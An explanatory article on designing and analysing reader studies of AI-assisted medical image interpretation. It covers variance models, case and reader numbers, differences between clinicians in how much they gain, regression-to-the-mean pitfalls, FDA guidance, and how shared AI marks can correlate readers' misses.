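In a fully crossed study, every reader reads every case in both conditions. This gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases but takes a lot of the readers' time. In a split design, each reader sees only some of the cases. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) compared human readers with a computer model of a reader. The study had only four human readers with limited time. It planned for 640 cases and gave each case to one reader, so each reader had 160 cases instead of 640.

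Splitting the cases among readers requires more cases, each with a confirmed diagnosis. A compromise is to divide the readers and cases into several groups and have each reader read every case in their group. *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs* (2023) describes other layouts, including one that gives each reader random batches of cases.

Whichever layout they choose, researchers should try to have the same readers work in both conditions. Using data from a comparison of two MRI displays, Hillis and Schartz (2018) calculated in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* that a fully crossed study needed 8 readers and 134 cases, or 2,144 readings. A study with different readers for each display needed 20 readers, 135 cases and 2,700 readings for the same power.

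### The Obuchowski–Rockette model

Each reader ends up with two accuracy scores, usually AUCs, one unaided and one assisted. The Obuchowski–Rockette model, one of the standard methods for analysing reader studies, breaks each score into parts:

θ̂(ij) = μ + τ(i) + R(j) + (τR)(ij) + ε(ij)

Here i is the condition (1 for unaided, 2 for assisted) and j is the reader.

- θ̂(ij) is the measured AUC of reader j in condition i.
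- μ is the overall average, and τ(i) is the shift that condition i produces on average. The average effect of assistance is τ(2) − τ(1).
- R(j) is how much better or worse reader j is than the average reader in both conditions.
- (τR)(ij) is the part of the score that is peculiar to that reader in that condition. Its variance is σ²(TR), and it is larger when the tool helps some readers more than others.
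- ε(ij) is measurement error, with variance σ²(ε). It arises because the reader saw only this set of cases and might judge the same image differently on another day.

The errors are correlated because everyone reads the same cases. If the set contains unusually faint cancers, all the scores fall. The model therefore includes three covariances, which measure how much two errors vary together. Cov1 covers errors from the same reader in different conditions, Cov2 from different readers in the same condition, and Cov3 from different readers in different conditions.

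Subtracting a reader's unaided score from the assisted one removes R(j), so it doesn't matter for this purpose that some readers are better than others. The variance of one reader's difference is 2[σ²(TR) + σ²(ε) − Cov1], and the covariance between two readers' differences is 2(Cov2 − Cov3). Averaging over r readers gives:

Variance of the average difference = (2/r)[σ²(TR) + σ²(ε) − Cov1 + (r − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

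The square root of this is the standard error. Cov1 is subtracted because each reader sees the same cases in both conditions, so much of the chance error is the same in both and cancels in the difference. The last term is the chance error in the tool's measured benefit that all the readers share. For example, the set may contain many cancers of a kind the tool is good at finding. Recruiting more readers does not average this error away.

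### Why more cases cannot replace readers

With more cases, the error variance and the three covariances all shrink. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* gives an example in which doubling the cases halves σ²(ε) and leaves σ²(TR) unchanged. With unlimited cases, the variance of the average difference would still be:

2σ²(TR)/r

Suppose σ(TR) is 0.02. The standard error of the average gain in AUC is √(2 × 0.0004 / 5), or about 0.013, with 5 readers and about 0.006 with 20. Allowing for the small number of readers, the 95% interval is about ±0.035 with 5 readers and ±0.013 with 20. So if five readers gained 0.03 in AUC on average, the researchers could not rule out that the tool has no average benefit for readers in general, however many cases the five read.

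The between-practitioner variation, which is the spread of readers' true effects, is √2 times σ(TR), though the two are easily confused. Hillis and Schartz show that the variance of these effects is twice σ²(TR), because each effect is a difference between two scores. A σ(TR) of 0.02 therefore means a between-practitioner variation of about 0.028.

Their MRI example shows how readers and cases trade off in real data. Five radiologists looked for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, in scans of 114 patients. The estimates were σ²(TR) = 0.00020, σ²(ε) = 0.00080, Cov1 = 0.00035 and Cov2 − Cov3 = 0.000105. Putting these into the formula gives the following standard errors:

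| Readers | 114 cases | 1,140 cases | Unlimited cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| 20 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Unlimited | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0 |

A study can run short of either. With 114 cases, even unlimited readers would only reduce the standard error from 0.021 to 0.014.

Hillis and Schartz found that a study like this needs 213 cases with 5 readers, 170 with 6, or 134 with 8 to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC. With 3 readers, even 2,000 cases are not enough. By the same formulas, no number of cases would be, because the chance of detecting that difference levels off at about 62%.

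Using 8 readers instead of 5 barely changes the total number of readings (2,144 versus 2,130), but the study needs 79 fewer cases and each person reads less. A hospital that can find more readers should usually do so before it collects more cases.

These numbers come from a comparison of two displays, and an AI tool could easily produce a larger σ(TR), since some readers follow its advice and others ignore it. According to Hillis and Schartz, researchers rarely publish their variance estimates, which makes later studies harder to plan.

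### Fixed and random readers

An analysis that treats readers as random regards them as a sample from a larger population. It supports a claim about similar readers whom the study never tested. An analysis that treats readers as fixed supports a claim only about the people who took part. Because their differences are no longer a source of uncertainty, σ²(TR) drops out of the formula:

(2/r)[σ²(ε) − Cov1 + (r − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

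Treating readers as fixed rather than random can change a study's result. In the MRI data, one display had an average AUC 0.044 higher than the other. With readers random, Hillis and Schartz give a 95% interval for the difference of −0.0004 to 0.088, which just includes zero. With readers fixed, their estimates imply an interval of about 0.007 to 0.080, which excludes zero. The same readings therefore support the claim that these five radiologists did better with one display, but fall just short of showing that radiologists in general do. The fixed analysis also needs fewer cases, 126 instead of 213 for five readers.

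Researchers can also treat the cases as fixed and the readers as random. The results then generalise to other readers, but only for the images in the study, which is rarely what a hospital wants to know.

A fixed-reader analysis is reasonable for a hospital whose six radiologists will all take part in the study and will be the tool's only users, although the result becomes less relevant as staff leave. A company that sells to hundreds of hospitals needs a random-reader analysis. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for a claim about readers in general. With fewer than four, they recommend a fixed-reader analysis.

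Treating readers as random in the analysis does not make them representative. If they are all enthusiasts who volunteered at one teaching hospital, the interval applies to other enthusiasts at similar hospitals. The standard average also gives every reader equal weight, so a hospital where caseloads differ between readers would have to reweight it.

Many reports don't make clear whether their results apply only to the readers studied or to readers in general. *Docs are ROCs* (2020) notes that researchers who pool sensitivity and specificity across readers almost always calculate confidence intervals from the number of cases and ignore the number of readers. With fewer than ten readers, this leaves out a large part of the uncertainty. Anyone using such a paper should treat the interval as applying only to the study's own readers, whatever the abstract implies.

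### What 34 cancer studies found

Zhao and colleagues searched for studies up to February 2024 that compared radiologists with and without AI on X-rays, CT or MRI. They found 34 and could pool 23 of them.

| | Unaided | Assisted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 67% (58% to 74%) | 79% (71% to 88%) |
| Specificity | 82% (75% to 88%) | 87% (82% to 91%) |

The overall gain was not statistically significant in the pooled analysis. This is weaker evidence against the tools than it seems, because the unaided and assisted results had to be pooled separately and then compared. Most of the studies used the same readers and cases in both conditions, so much of the uncertainty would have cancelled if each study had reported its paired difference with a confidence interval, but only two did. The 12-point gain in sensitivity might be quite well established, but no one can check this from the published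 reports.

The study designs are a bigger worry. The median number of readers was 5.5, and eight studies had only two or three, which is too few to support a claim about radiologists in general. Four studies let readers revise their first answers with no washout interval, and four more did not report how they dealt with readers' memory of the earlier reading. On average, 49% of the cases had cancer. Zhao and colleagues had some or high concern about bias in 17 of the 34 studies, mostly because of the order of the readings. Only one study in the pooled analysis stated the threshold at which a reading counted as positive, so the pooled figures combine results from an unknown mix of thresholds.

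Readers' memory of the cases does not seem to explain the gain. When the reviewers removed seven studies that had no washout interval or did not report reading order, sensitivity still rose from 61% to 74% and specificity from 81% to 87%. The 16 remaining studies could still share other faults, including the high proportion of cancers.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

An older Swedish study shows how much that proportion might matter. The researchers used mammograms from 758 women who had routine screening at Karolinska University Hospital between 2010 and 2013, half of whom were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. Three breast radiologists repeated the screening workflow, with two readings and a consensus discussion, first unaided and then, after six weeks, with a commercial AI tool. Nobody told them how many of the women had cancer. The hospital still had its original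 decisions, so the researchers could compare them with the unaided and AI-assisted results for the same women.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers recalled, of 379 | Healthy women recalled, of 379 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 232 | 6 |
| Study, unaided | 81% | 67% | 307 | 124 |
| Study, assisted | 75% | 86% | 284 | 53 |

The unaided radiologists in the study recalled a third of the healthy women, which no screening programme could sustain. The researchers attribute this to the radiologists gradually noticing how common cancer was in the set and becoming more willing to recall women. The FDA calls this context bias. Other differences may have contributed, since these were not the original radiologists, they had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and their decisions did not affect patients.

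The tool's apparent effect reverses with the choice of baseline. Compared with unaided reading in the study, assistance lowered sensitivity by 6 points and raised specificity by 19. Compared with the original screening, assisted reading had 14 points higher sensitivity and 12 points lower specificity. Neither comparison shows what the tool would do in a clinic. The researchers used a threshold from an earlier study, which had matched the tool's specificity to that of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, so assistance moved these readers back towards a normal recall rate. Radiologists in a real clinic are already near that rate, and the tool might change their decisions much less. Some of the drop in sensitivity also came from readers accepting the tool's false negatives.

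In this study, assisted reading always came second, so the effect of the tool cannot be separated from the effect of practice. The p-values (below 0.001) came from a test that does not account for differences between readers, and with only three readers, they provide little evidence about other radiologists.

More recent studies still have this problem. In the Singapore study, half of the 500 mammograms were again from women with cancer, which its designers defended as efficient. The average proportion in the Zhao and colleagues review was almost the same, so many of the unaided results in that review could have shifted in the same way, though nobody can tell from the pooled figures by how much. Using AUC gives some protection, because a reader who becomes more willing to recall patients moves along the ROC curve without changing the area under it. But the FDA warns that enrichment can also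 bias the AUC.

A hospital that has kept the original clinical decisions on its study cases can, with little extra work, compare them with its readers' unaided decisions in the study. If the readers recalled many more healthy patients than the clinic did, the hospital should not expect the measured effect of assistance to carry over to clinical practice.

### What the FDA asks for

US regulations require the makers of some image-analysis tools to show that the tool improves readers' performance in its intended population. In non-binding guidance on how to do this, the FDA asks for a protocol, written in advance, that states the hypothesis, success criteria and statistical analysis, and justifies the numbers of readers and cases. The guidance sets no minimum number of readers. Confidence intervals should allow for variation among both readers and cases and, where relevant, for uncertainty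 about who had the disease. The people who decide the true diagnosis should not also be readers in the study.

The usual comparator is a clinician without the tool, although the FDA says that double reading by two clinicians may be suitable for a tool that acts as a second reader. The FDA also discourages companies from retraining a tool and testing it again on the same cases, because the tool may become tuned to those cases.

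This guidance covers only tools that detect and mark possible abnormalities on radiology images. It does not cover tools that offer a diagnosis, or triage tools that notify clinicians about urgent scans. FDA's wider guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is a draft, and one FDA agenda put the final version on its B-list of planned documents. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI, including before they reach the market (FDA, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* reported that AI guidance is also among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026).

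## Measuring how the effect differs between practitioners

A typical reader study has five or six readers, so the variance model gives only a rough estimate of how much the effect of assistance differs between them. A much larger chest X-ray experiment tested 227 radiologists, and its data are public under the name Collab-CXR. Yu and colleagues used the data in 2024 to study which radiologists gain from AI, and *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) gives a somewhat different answer.

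### The Collab-CXR experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited most of their radiologists through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and the rest from a Vietnamese health system. The radiologists read stored X-rays from 324 Stanford patients and used a slider to give the probability of each finding, such as fluid around the lung or a broken rib. The tool, an image classifier called CheXpert, showed its probabilities for 15 findings. In some conditions the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, which the tool did not have. Before starting, the radiologists looked at 50 example cases with the tool's output.

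Five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital read every case, and the average of their probabilities served as the reference standard. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with that panel, so a radiologist who spotted something the panel missed would score lower.

The experiment had three designs.

| Design | Radiologists | Patients each | Assisted and unaided readings |
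| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 159 | 60 | Different patients in each condition |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | Every patient in every condition, over four sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | Every patient unaided first, then with the tool |

In design 1, no radiologist can remember a case from an earlier reading, but one may by chance get harder patients in one condition, which makes estimates of individual effects noisy. Design 2 removes that noise but requires 240 readings per radiologist. Design 3, like any sequential study, can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of looking at the case a second time.

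Agarwal and colleagues found no improvement in average diagnostic quality, even though the tool alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The tool helped when radiologists were unsure and did harm when they were confident. A hospital would want to know whether an average near zero means that a tool does nothing for anyone or that it helps some people and harms others about equally.

### Separating real differences from chance

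Measured effects differ between clinicians even when the true effects are identical, because each clinician reads a limited number of cases. To estimate the real spread, an evaluator subtracts the part that chance would produce:

True variance = variance of the measured effects − average squared standard error

Suppose the effects measured for each practitioner in a department have a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points, and each has a standard error of 3 points. The variance of the true effects is then 3.6² − 3², or about 4, so their standard deviation is about 2 points. More than two thirds of the variance in the measured effects is due to chance.

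The same reasoning applies to each person. A clinician with an extreme result probably has a less extreme true effect, so the best estimate lies between the person's own result and the group's average. Statisticians call this shrinkage:

Shrunk effect = mean + [true variance / (true variance + standard error²)] × (measured effect − mean)

For example, a clinician might measure 4 points worse with the tool in a department where the mean effect is +1. The weight on the clinician's own result is 4 / (4 + 9), or 0.31, so the shrunk effect is 1 + 0.31 × (−5), or about −0.5. The true effect has a standard deviation of about 1.7 around that estimate, which gives a 95% range from −3.8 to +2.7 and a 63% chance that the tool makes this clinician worse. A manager who took the tool away from every clinician with a result like this would be wrong more than a third of the time.

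Reducing the standard error from 3 to 1 would take nine times as many cases. The same result of −4 would then shrink only to −3, and there would be hardly any doubt that the clinician was worse off.

In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 32 clinicians to judge the likely cause of patients' hoarseness from voice recordings and basic information. Each clinician assessed 25 patients, then reviewed the same patients one to two weeks later with an AI model's assessment. In 142 of the 800 paired assessments, the answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. At that rate, one clinician's measured gain over 25 patients has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which makes it nearly useless for judging that person. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take about 190 patients per clinician,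 all of whom must have the disease if the measure is sensitivity.

Shrinkage also depends on using the right group mean. If trainees gain much more than senior staff, the evaluator should pull a trainee's result towards the trainees' mean. The method pulls all unusual results towards the group mean, including those of the occasional clinician whose performance the tool really does make much worse.

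### The share of practitioners made worse

The mean and the spread together give an estimate of how many practitioners a tool makes worse. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, the share below zero is:

Share made worse = Φ(−mean / spread)

A tool that helps clinicians on average could still make some of them worse. If its effects across clinicians are normally distributed with a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 2, the share it makes worse is Φ(−0.5), or 31%, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x.

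The formula estimates the share of clinicians with negative effects better than a count does. In this department, counting measured effects would give about 39%, which is too high because chance spreads the results out. Counting shrunk effects would give about 18%, which is too low because shrinkage gives the best guess for each clinician but leaves the guesses as a group too close together.

Many of the 31% lose very little. If the hospital only cares about losses of more than 2 points, the share falls to Φ(−1.5), or 7%. Evaluators should choose this threshold before they see the results. The share counts clinicians, not patients, so it doesn't account for caseload.

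The estimated share of clinicians made worse is only as accurate as the estimated spread. With eight readers, even if each were measured perfectly, an estimated spread of 2 would have a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 4.1, so the share made worse could be anywhere from 22% to 40%. With 140 readers, that range would be 29% to 33%. The formula also assumes a normal distribution. If most clinicians gain a little and a few lose a lot, it will give the wrong share, and a small study could not detect the problem.

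### How much the radiologists differed

Yu and colleagues analysed 140 of the radiologists, 107 from design 1 and all 33 from design 2. Their main measure was absolute error, the gap between a radiologist's probability and the panel's on a scale from 0 to 100. They defined the effect of assistance as the fall in that error, so a positive number again means an improvement.

After shrinkage, the effects ranged from −1.295 to +1.440. They are small because most of the 15 findings are absent from most X-rays, so errors are small to begin with; radiologists' average unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14. On the broader question of whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from −8.9 to +5.6.

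Which practitioners seem to do worse with the tool depends on the measure. Averaged over the findings, the tool's effect on individual practitioners ranged from +1.9 to +11.8 percentage points for sensitivity and from −4.0 to +3.1 for specificity. A hospital that looked only at sensitivity would conclude that the tool helped everyone.

When Yu and colleagues split the radiologists at the median effect, the upper half had improved by 0.47 on average and the lower half had got worse by 0.36. If the true effects are normally distributed, these figures imply a mean of about +0.06 and a standard deviation of at least 0.5, so roughly 45% of the radiologists, or slightly more, would have got worse. This estimate is rough, since a small change in the mean would change the share a lot, and most of the losses are small. But it suggests that the average effect in this experiment is near zero because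 gains and losses cancel out.

### Experience did not predict who gained

Yu and colleagues used survey answers from 136 radiologists to test whether three characteristics could predict who would benefit from AI assistance: more than six years of experience, a specialism in chest radiology, and previous use of AI tools. None of them separated the radiologists who gained from those who lost. They then combined all three in one model, fitted it on half of the radiologists and predicted the effects in the other half. The group predicted to benefit more improved by 0.070, which was less than the 0.091 improvement in the group predicted to benefit less.

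A perfect predictor would have produced a gap of 0.83, the distance between the upper and lower halves. The intervals around the two predicted groups were about ±0.3, so the data rule out a very good predictor but not a modest one. Even so, this experiment does not support giving the tool only to junior radiologists on the theory that they need it most.

The tool's accuracy on the individual case mattered much more. When its probability was within 20 points of the panel's, assistance reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 on average. When it was more than 80 points off, assistance increased their error by 16.8. The tool was rarely this far off (371 readings, against 176,130 in the accurate group), but when it was, radiologists evidently did not reliably notice. Hou and colleagues found a similar pattern with voice recordings, where clinicians' accuracy rose by 14.7 points when the model was right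 and fell by 8.7 when it was wrong.

### Regression to the mean

Skill is another obvious predictor. Weak readers have more room to improve, and many studies report that they gain the most. Some of those findings are probably artefacts of regression to the mean.

Suppose two radiologists both have a true error of 10, and a tool has no effect on either. In the unaided test, one scores 12 through bad luck and the other scores 8 through good luck. That luck doesn't carry over to the test with the tool, so both then score about 10. The tool appears to have helped the "weak" radiologist by 2 points and hurt the "strong" one by 2.

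The trouble is that one unlucky result enters the calculation twice, once as low skill and once as a large gain. If the true effect has nothing to do with skill, a regression of gain on unaided error will still find a slope of:

Chance variance / (true variance in skill + chance variance)

Even when a tool has no effect, a true variance of 4 and a chance variance of 1 give a slope of 0.2, so each extra point of unaided error seems to bring 0.2 points of extra gain.

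The remedy, split sampling, is to measure skill on one set of cases and the gain on another, so that luck in the first set is independent of luck in the second. Yu and colleagues did this one case at a time. They used a radiologist's unaided error on that case to calculate the gain, and the average error on all the other unaided cases to measure skill. They also corrected for attenuation, a separate problem in which a noisy measure of skill flattens the slope, by dividing the slope by the share of the measured variation in skill that is real.

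They also ran the analysis the wrong way, using the same cases to measure both unaided error and gain. This produced a coefficient of 0.357 (p < 0.001), meaning that each extra point of unaided error went with about 0.36 points of extra gain. With separate cases, the coefficient was still positive but not distinguishable from zero. The average effects in five groups show how much the results differed between the two analyses.

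| Unaided error | Effect, same cases | Effect, separate cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | −1.15 | −0.25 |
| Second | +0.08 | −0.21 |
| Third | +0.66 | +0.59 |
| Fourth | +0.98 | +0.30 |
| Highest | +0.41 | −0.42 |

In the middle column, the best readers clearly do worse with the tool, and a hospital might reasonably exempt them from using it. In the right-hand column, their loss is about a fifth as large, and the interval (−0.70 to +0.21) includes zero.

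When the 15 findings were tested separately, three showed a link between radiologists' skill on some cases and their gain from the tool on others, but none of these links remained significant after correction for the 15 tests. Radiologists with low unaided error mostly had low assisted error too, so their ranking changed little with the tool.

If a study sorts clinicians into strong and weak groups using the same readings it uses to measure their gain, a table showing that weak performers improved most is close to worthless as evidence about the tool. Some clinicians may land in the weak group through bad luck and score better next time even without the tool. Sorting by job title or years of experience avoids this problem, because luck in the test can't change either.

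### Skill together with calibration

Martin went back to the data with a hypothesis from an earlier experiment, in which ordinary people guessed from photographs whether someone was over 21. The people who gained most from AI were less accurate on their own but judged their own accuracy realistically. Knowing when you are likely to be wrong should help you decide when to follow advice.

He used yes-or-no accuracy instead of probability error, counting an answer as "yes" if the radiologist's probability was above 50%. Across all 227 radiologists and 15 findings, accuracy was 90.09% unaided and 90.61% assisted, a gain of 0.52 percentage points, or about one more correct judgment in every 190. This doesn't really contradict the flat average effect that Agarwal and colleagues reported, because the gain is small and their main analysis covered just two broad findings.

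Martin's second trait was calibration, the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and actual accuracy. Someone who is right 90% of the time and is 96% confident on average has a gap of 6 points, and someone equally accurate with 91% confidence has a gap of 1 and is better calibrated. Martin measured both traits on cases other than the one used for the gain, following the logic of split sampling, and fitted:

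Gain = constant + design + a × accuracy + c × calibration

The coefficients below show how many percentage points the gain changes when a trait is one standard deviation higher.

| Analysis | Accuracy (a) | Calibration (c) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy alone, all 227 | −0.34 (−0.68 to 0.00) | |
| Calibration alone, all 227 | | −0.01 (−0.34 to 0.33) |
| Both, all 227 | −0.69 (−1.17 to −0.20) | +0.49 (0.06 to 0.93) |
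| Both, design 1 | −0.75 (−1.53 to 0.03) | +0.48 (−0.21 to 1.17) |
| Both, design 2 | −0.41 (−0.69 to −0.13) | +0.15 (−0.14 to 0.44) |
| Both, design 3 | −0.70 (−1.40 to 0.01) | +0.81 (0.20 to 1.42) |
| Both, subsample of 140 | −0.43 (−1.08 to 0.22) | +0.34 (−0.23 to 0.91) |

In a model that included both accuracy and calibration, less accurate radiologists gained more, and so did better calibrated ones. Neither association is clear when the traits are tested separately. Accurate radiologists also tend to be well calibrated (the coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.7), so the two opposing associations largely cancel when the model includes only one trait.

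Martin's results differ less from those of Yu and colleagues than they first appear to. When only skill is considered, weaker readers gained somewhat more in both analyses, but neither difference was statistically significant. Martin's result is clearer because he added calibration and scored decisions instead of probabilities. His sample was also larger, as it includes the 35 radiologists in design 3 and another 52 from design 1. Yu and colleagues' code seems to have left out those 52 because they saw the tool's output only after a first reading.

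When Martin ran the joint model on 140 radiologists, using a list supplied with that code, both coefficients kept their signs but shrank, and their intervals included zero. He doesn't treat the list as a confirmed match to the original sample. A smaller sample would widen the intervals anyway, so this result does not confirm the finding, but it isn't evidence against it either.

The accuracy result is fairly robust, since it stays negative in every version of the analysis. The calibration result is less robust. It is largest in design 3, where the tool came with a second look at the case, and without that design the estimate is 0.39, with an interval that includes zero (−0.12 to 0.90). It is also weaker under two other ways of scoring confidence. The analysis was not preregistered, and Martin is a co-author of the photograph study whose pattern it supports.

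Even if both associations are real, they would do little to help a hospital decide who should have the tool. Accounting for their correlation, the two traits together predict a spread in gains of only about half a percentage point between radiologists. Measuring the traits also requires each radiologist to read a set of test cases and state probabilities. A hospital willing to do this could have the same radiologists read more cases with the tool and measure the gain directly, which is what Yu and colleagues recommend.

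### Does AI narrow the differences between clinicians?

Ostrovsky and colleagues describe the hope that AI would reduce variation in care. Whether it does depends on who gains. A clinician's assisted performance is the unaided performance plus the effect of assistance, so:

Variance assisted = variance unaided + variance of the effect + 2 × covariance of unaided performance and effect

Differences in the tool's effect always add variance to clinicians' accuracy with the tool. The tool therefore narrows the gap between clinicians only if weaker ones gain enough more than stronger ones to offset the added variance. Suppose the standard deviation across clinicians is 5 points for unaided accuracy and 2 points for the tool's effect. If the effect is unrelated to skill, the standard deviation of accuracy with the tool rises to 5.4 points. It falls below 5 only if the correlation between skill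 and effect is below −0.2. At a correlation of −0.5, it is 4.4.

In some recent studies outside radiology, AI tools narrowed the gap between practitioners. *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026) compared physicians at three levels of seniority on stored cases. On the diagnostic tasks, the three groups' average accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 60.9% unaided and from 65.0% to 68.0% with the tool, so the gap between the best and worst group fell from 8.4 points to 3.0. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), all eight pathologists improved. Juniors gained 12.5 points and seniors 4.4.

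Part of the difference in benefit between junior and senior clinicians can come from the scale used to measure it. If juniors start at 75% accuracy and seniors at 91%, a tool that halves everyone's errors will raise the juniors by 12.5 percentage points and the seniors by 4.5. The gap narrows in percentage points, but the relative reduction in errors is the same for both groups. Both descriptions are true, but percentage points matter more for patients because they give the number of wrong diagnoses avoided per 100 cases.

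Hou and colleagues' results show how easily a tool can appear to greatly narrow the gap between junior and senior clinicians when the groups are small. Postgraduate trainees gained 13.3 points and chief physicians 3.3, but each group had only six people. When the researchers divided all 32 clinicians into less and more experienced groups, the gains were 8.0 and 6.0 points, with no clear difference between them (interaction odds ratio 0.90, 0.57 to 1.42).

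The evidence from colonoscopy is mixed. AI tools mark possible polyps on the live video, and the usual measure is the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared 17,604 patients at one Chinese hospital before and after it installed such a tool.

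| Endoscopists | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 26.1% | 28.8% |
| Women | 30.1% | 31.5% |
| Less experienced | 25.7% | 24.4% |

The men's improvement was statistically significant and the women's was not, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI reduced the disparity between them. But a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another do not show that the groups differ. Calculated from the raw counts, the men's gain was 1.3 points larger, with an interval from about −1.9 to +4.5. The interval would probably be wider if the calculation accounted for each endoscopist having examined many patients.

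Detection improved among highly experienced endoscopists but did not change significantly among less experienced ones, so the tool may have widened the gap between experience levels while narrowing the one between men and women. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a partly randomised trial, had a similar result. The share of patients in whom experts found adenomas was 12.6 percentage points higher with the tool, while non-experts showed no significant gain, possibly because there were few of them. But in *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, trainees found adenomas in 51.5% of examinations with AI and 27.2% without, though only 33 of their examinations used AI. The same study found no significant benefit for experienced doctors with low detection rates, a group of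 two people.

Perhaps colonoscopy differs from reading a stored image because the tool can only mark what the camera shows, and an inexperienced doctor may not get a good view of the whole bowel. None of these studies tests that explanation.

### Why narrower is not the same as better

Suppose three clinicians have diagnostic accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. One tool brings them all to 65%, which eliminates the differences between them but lowers their average accuracy by five percentage points. Another tool raises their accuracies to 66%, 78% and 90%, so every clinician improves even though the differences between them grow.

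AI can narrow the gap between practitioners by making the best ones worse as well as by making the weakest ones better. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of generative AI at work, describes a customer-support company where the least skilled staff resolved 30% more problems per hour with AI, while the most skilled staff's work declined slightly in quality. A hospital's best diagnosticians could also get worse if they began to defer to a tool less accurate than they are. The review also describes an experiment with 133 patent lawyers in which AI improved juniors' drafts more than seniors'. On a later task without AI, only the seniors had kept an advantage, so the results with AI had understated the difference between the two groups.

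Clinicians can also agree because they are all making the same error. *Real-world implementation of AI-assisted starting gonadotropin dosing in routine ovarian stimulation* found that fertility doctors who used an AI system chose less varied starting doses of a hormone, but it cautions against inferring better outcomes from this. Advice doesn't always make doctors agree more. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, an older experiment on doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs, doctors' doses became more alike when the recommendation was lower than their usual practice and less alike when it was higher. One plausible reason for the wider spread is that some doctors followed the higher recommendation and others ignored it.

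A hospital that wants to reduce unequal care should therefore identify its weakest clinicians on one set of cases, then measure their accuracy with and without the tool on another. It should also check that its strongest clinicians are no less accurate with the tool.

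## Testing a decision that passes through several people

If two readers each catch 80% of cancers and their misses are independent, together they catch 96% when a flag from either reader is enough, and 64% when both must flag the case. Their combined rate depends on how the hospital combines their decisions and how often they miss the same patients, and testing each reader separately measures neither.

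### Three rules for combining two readings

A hospital with two readers can recall a woman if either of them wants to, recall her only if both do, or send disagreements to arbitration. Suppose each reader misses 20% of cancers and wrongly recalls 10% of healthy women. If m is each reader's miss rate, the share of cancers that both miss is:

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

ρ is the correlation between the two readers' errors. It is 0 when a miss by one reader makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 when they always miss the same cancers. If each reader misses 20% of cancers and their errors are independent, 0.2² = 4% of cancers get past both readers. If ρ is 0.5, that rises to 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%.

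The same formula works for false alarms. The table assumes that the arbitrator makes the right decision in 75% of disagreements.

| Rule | Cancers caught, independent errors | Cancers caught, correlation 0.5 | Healthy women recalled, independent errors | Healthy women recalled, correlation 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall if either reader would | 96% | 88% | 19% | 14.5% |
| Recall only if both would | 64% | 72% | 1% | 5.5% |
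| Arbitrate disagreements | 88% | 84% | 5.5% | 7.8% |

With arbitration, correlated errors make the team worse on both measures. The readers disagree on 32% of cancers when their errors are independent but on only 16% when the correlation is 0.5, so the arbitrator has fewer chances to correct a mistake.

Readers who never confer still make correlated errors, because a faint cancer is hard for all of them to see. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine decisions, adds that people tend to rely on similar information even when they decide independently, and that social influence can make their errors more alike.

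### How a shared tool can produce shared misses

Suppose both readers see the same AI marks. The tool marks 80% of cancers, and each reader misses 10% of the marked cancers and 60% of the unmarked ones. Each reader's miss rate is still 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. But together they miss 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 36% = 8% of cancers, twice as many as they would if their errors were independent. A study that tested the readers one at a time would show no effect from the tool.

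There is good evidence that readers look less carefully where a tool has marked nothing. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an experiment by Taib and colleagues with 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI had missed the cancer. Readers caught 71% of those cancers without the tool and 39% with it. If two such readers worked separately, both would miss about 8% of these cancers without the tool (0.29²) and 37% with it (0.61²). The figures for pairs are only a projection, since the experiment tested individuals, and 14 cases is a small sample.

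Several studies report that readers agree more when they use the same tool. On scales where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement rose from 0.26 to 0.72 in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, and from 0.52 to 0.74 in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*. It hardly changed in *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (0.58 without AI and 0.57 with it). But agreement also rises when everyone becomes more accurate, so these figures don't show whether the readers shared more errors. The radiologists in the fracture study were hardly following the tool blindly. At least five of them contradicted it in 86 instances, and they were right in 76 of those.

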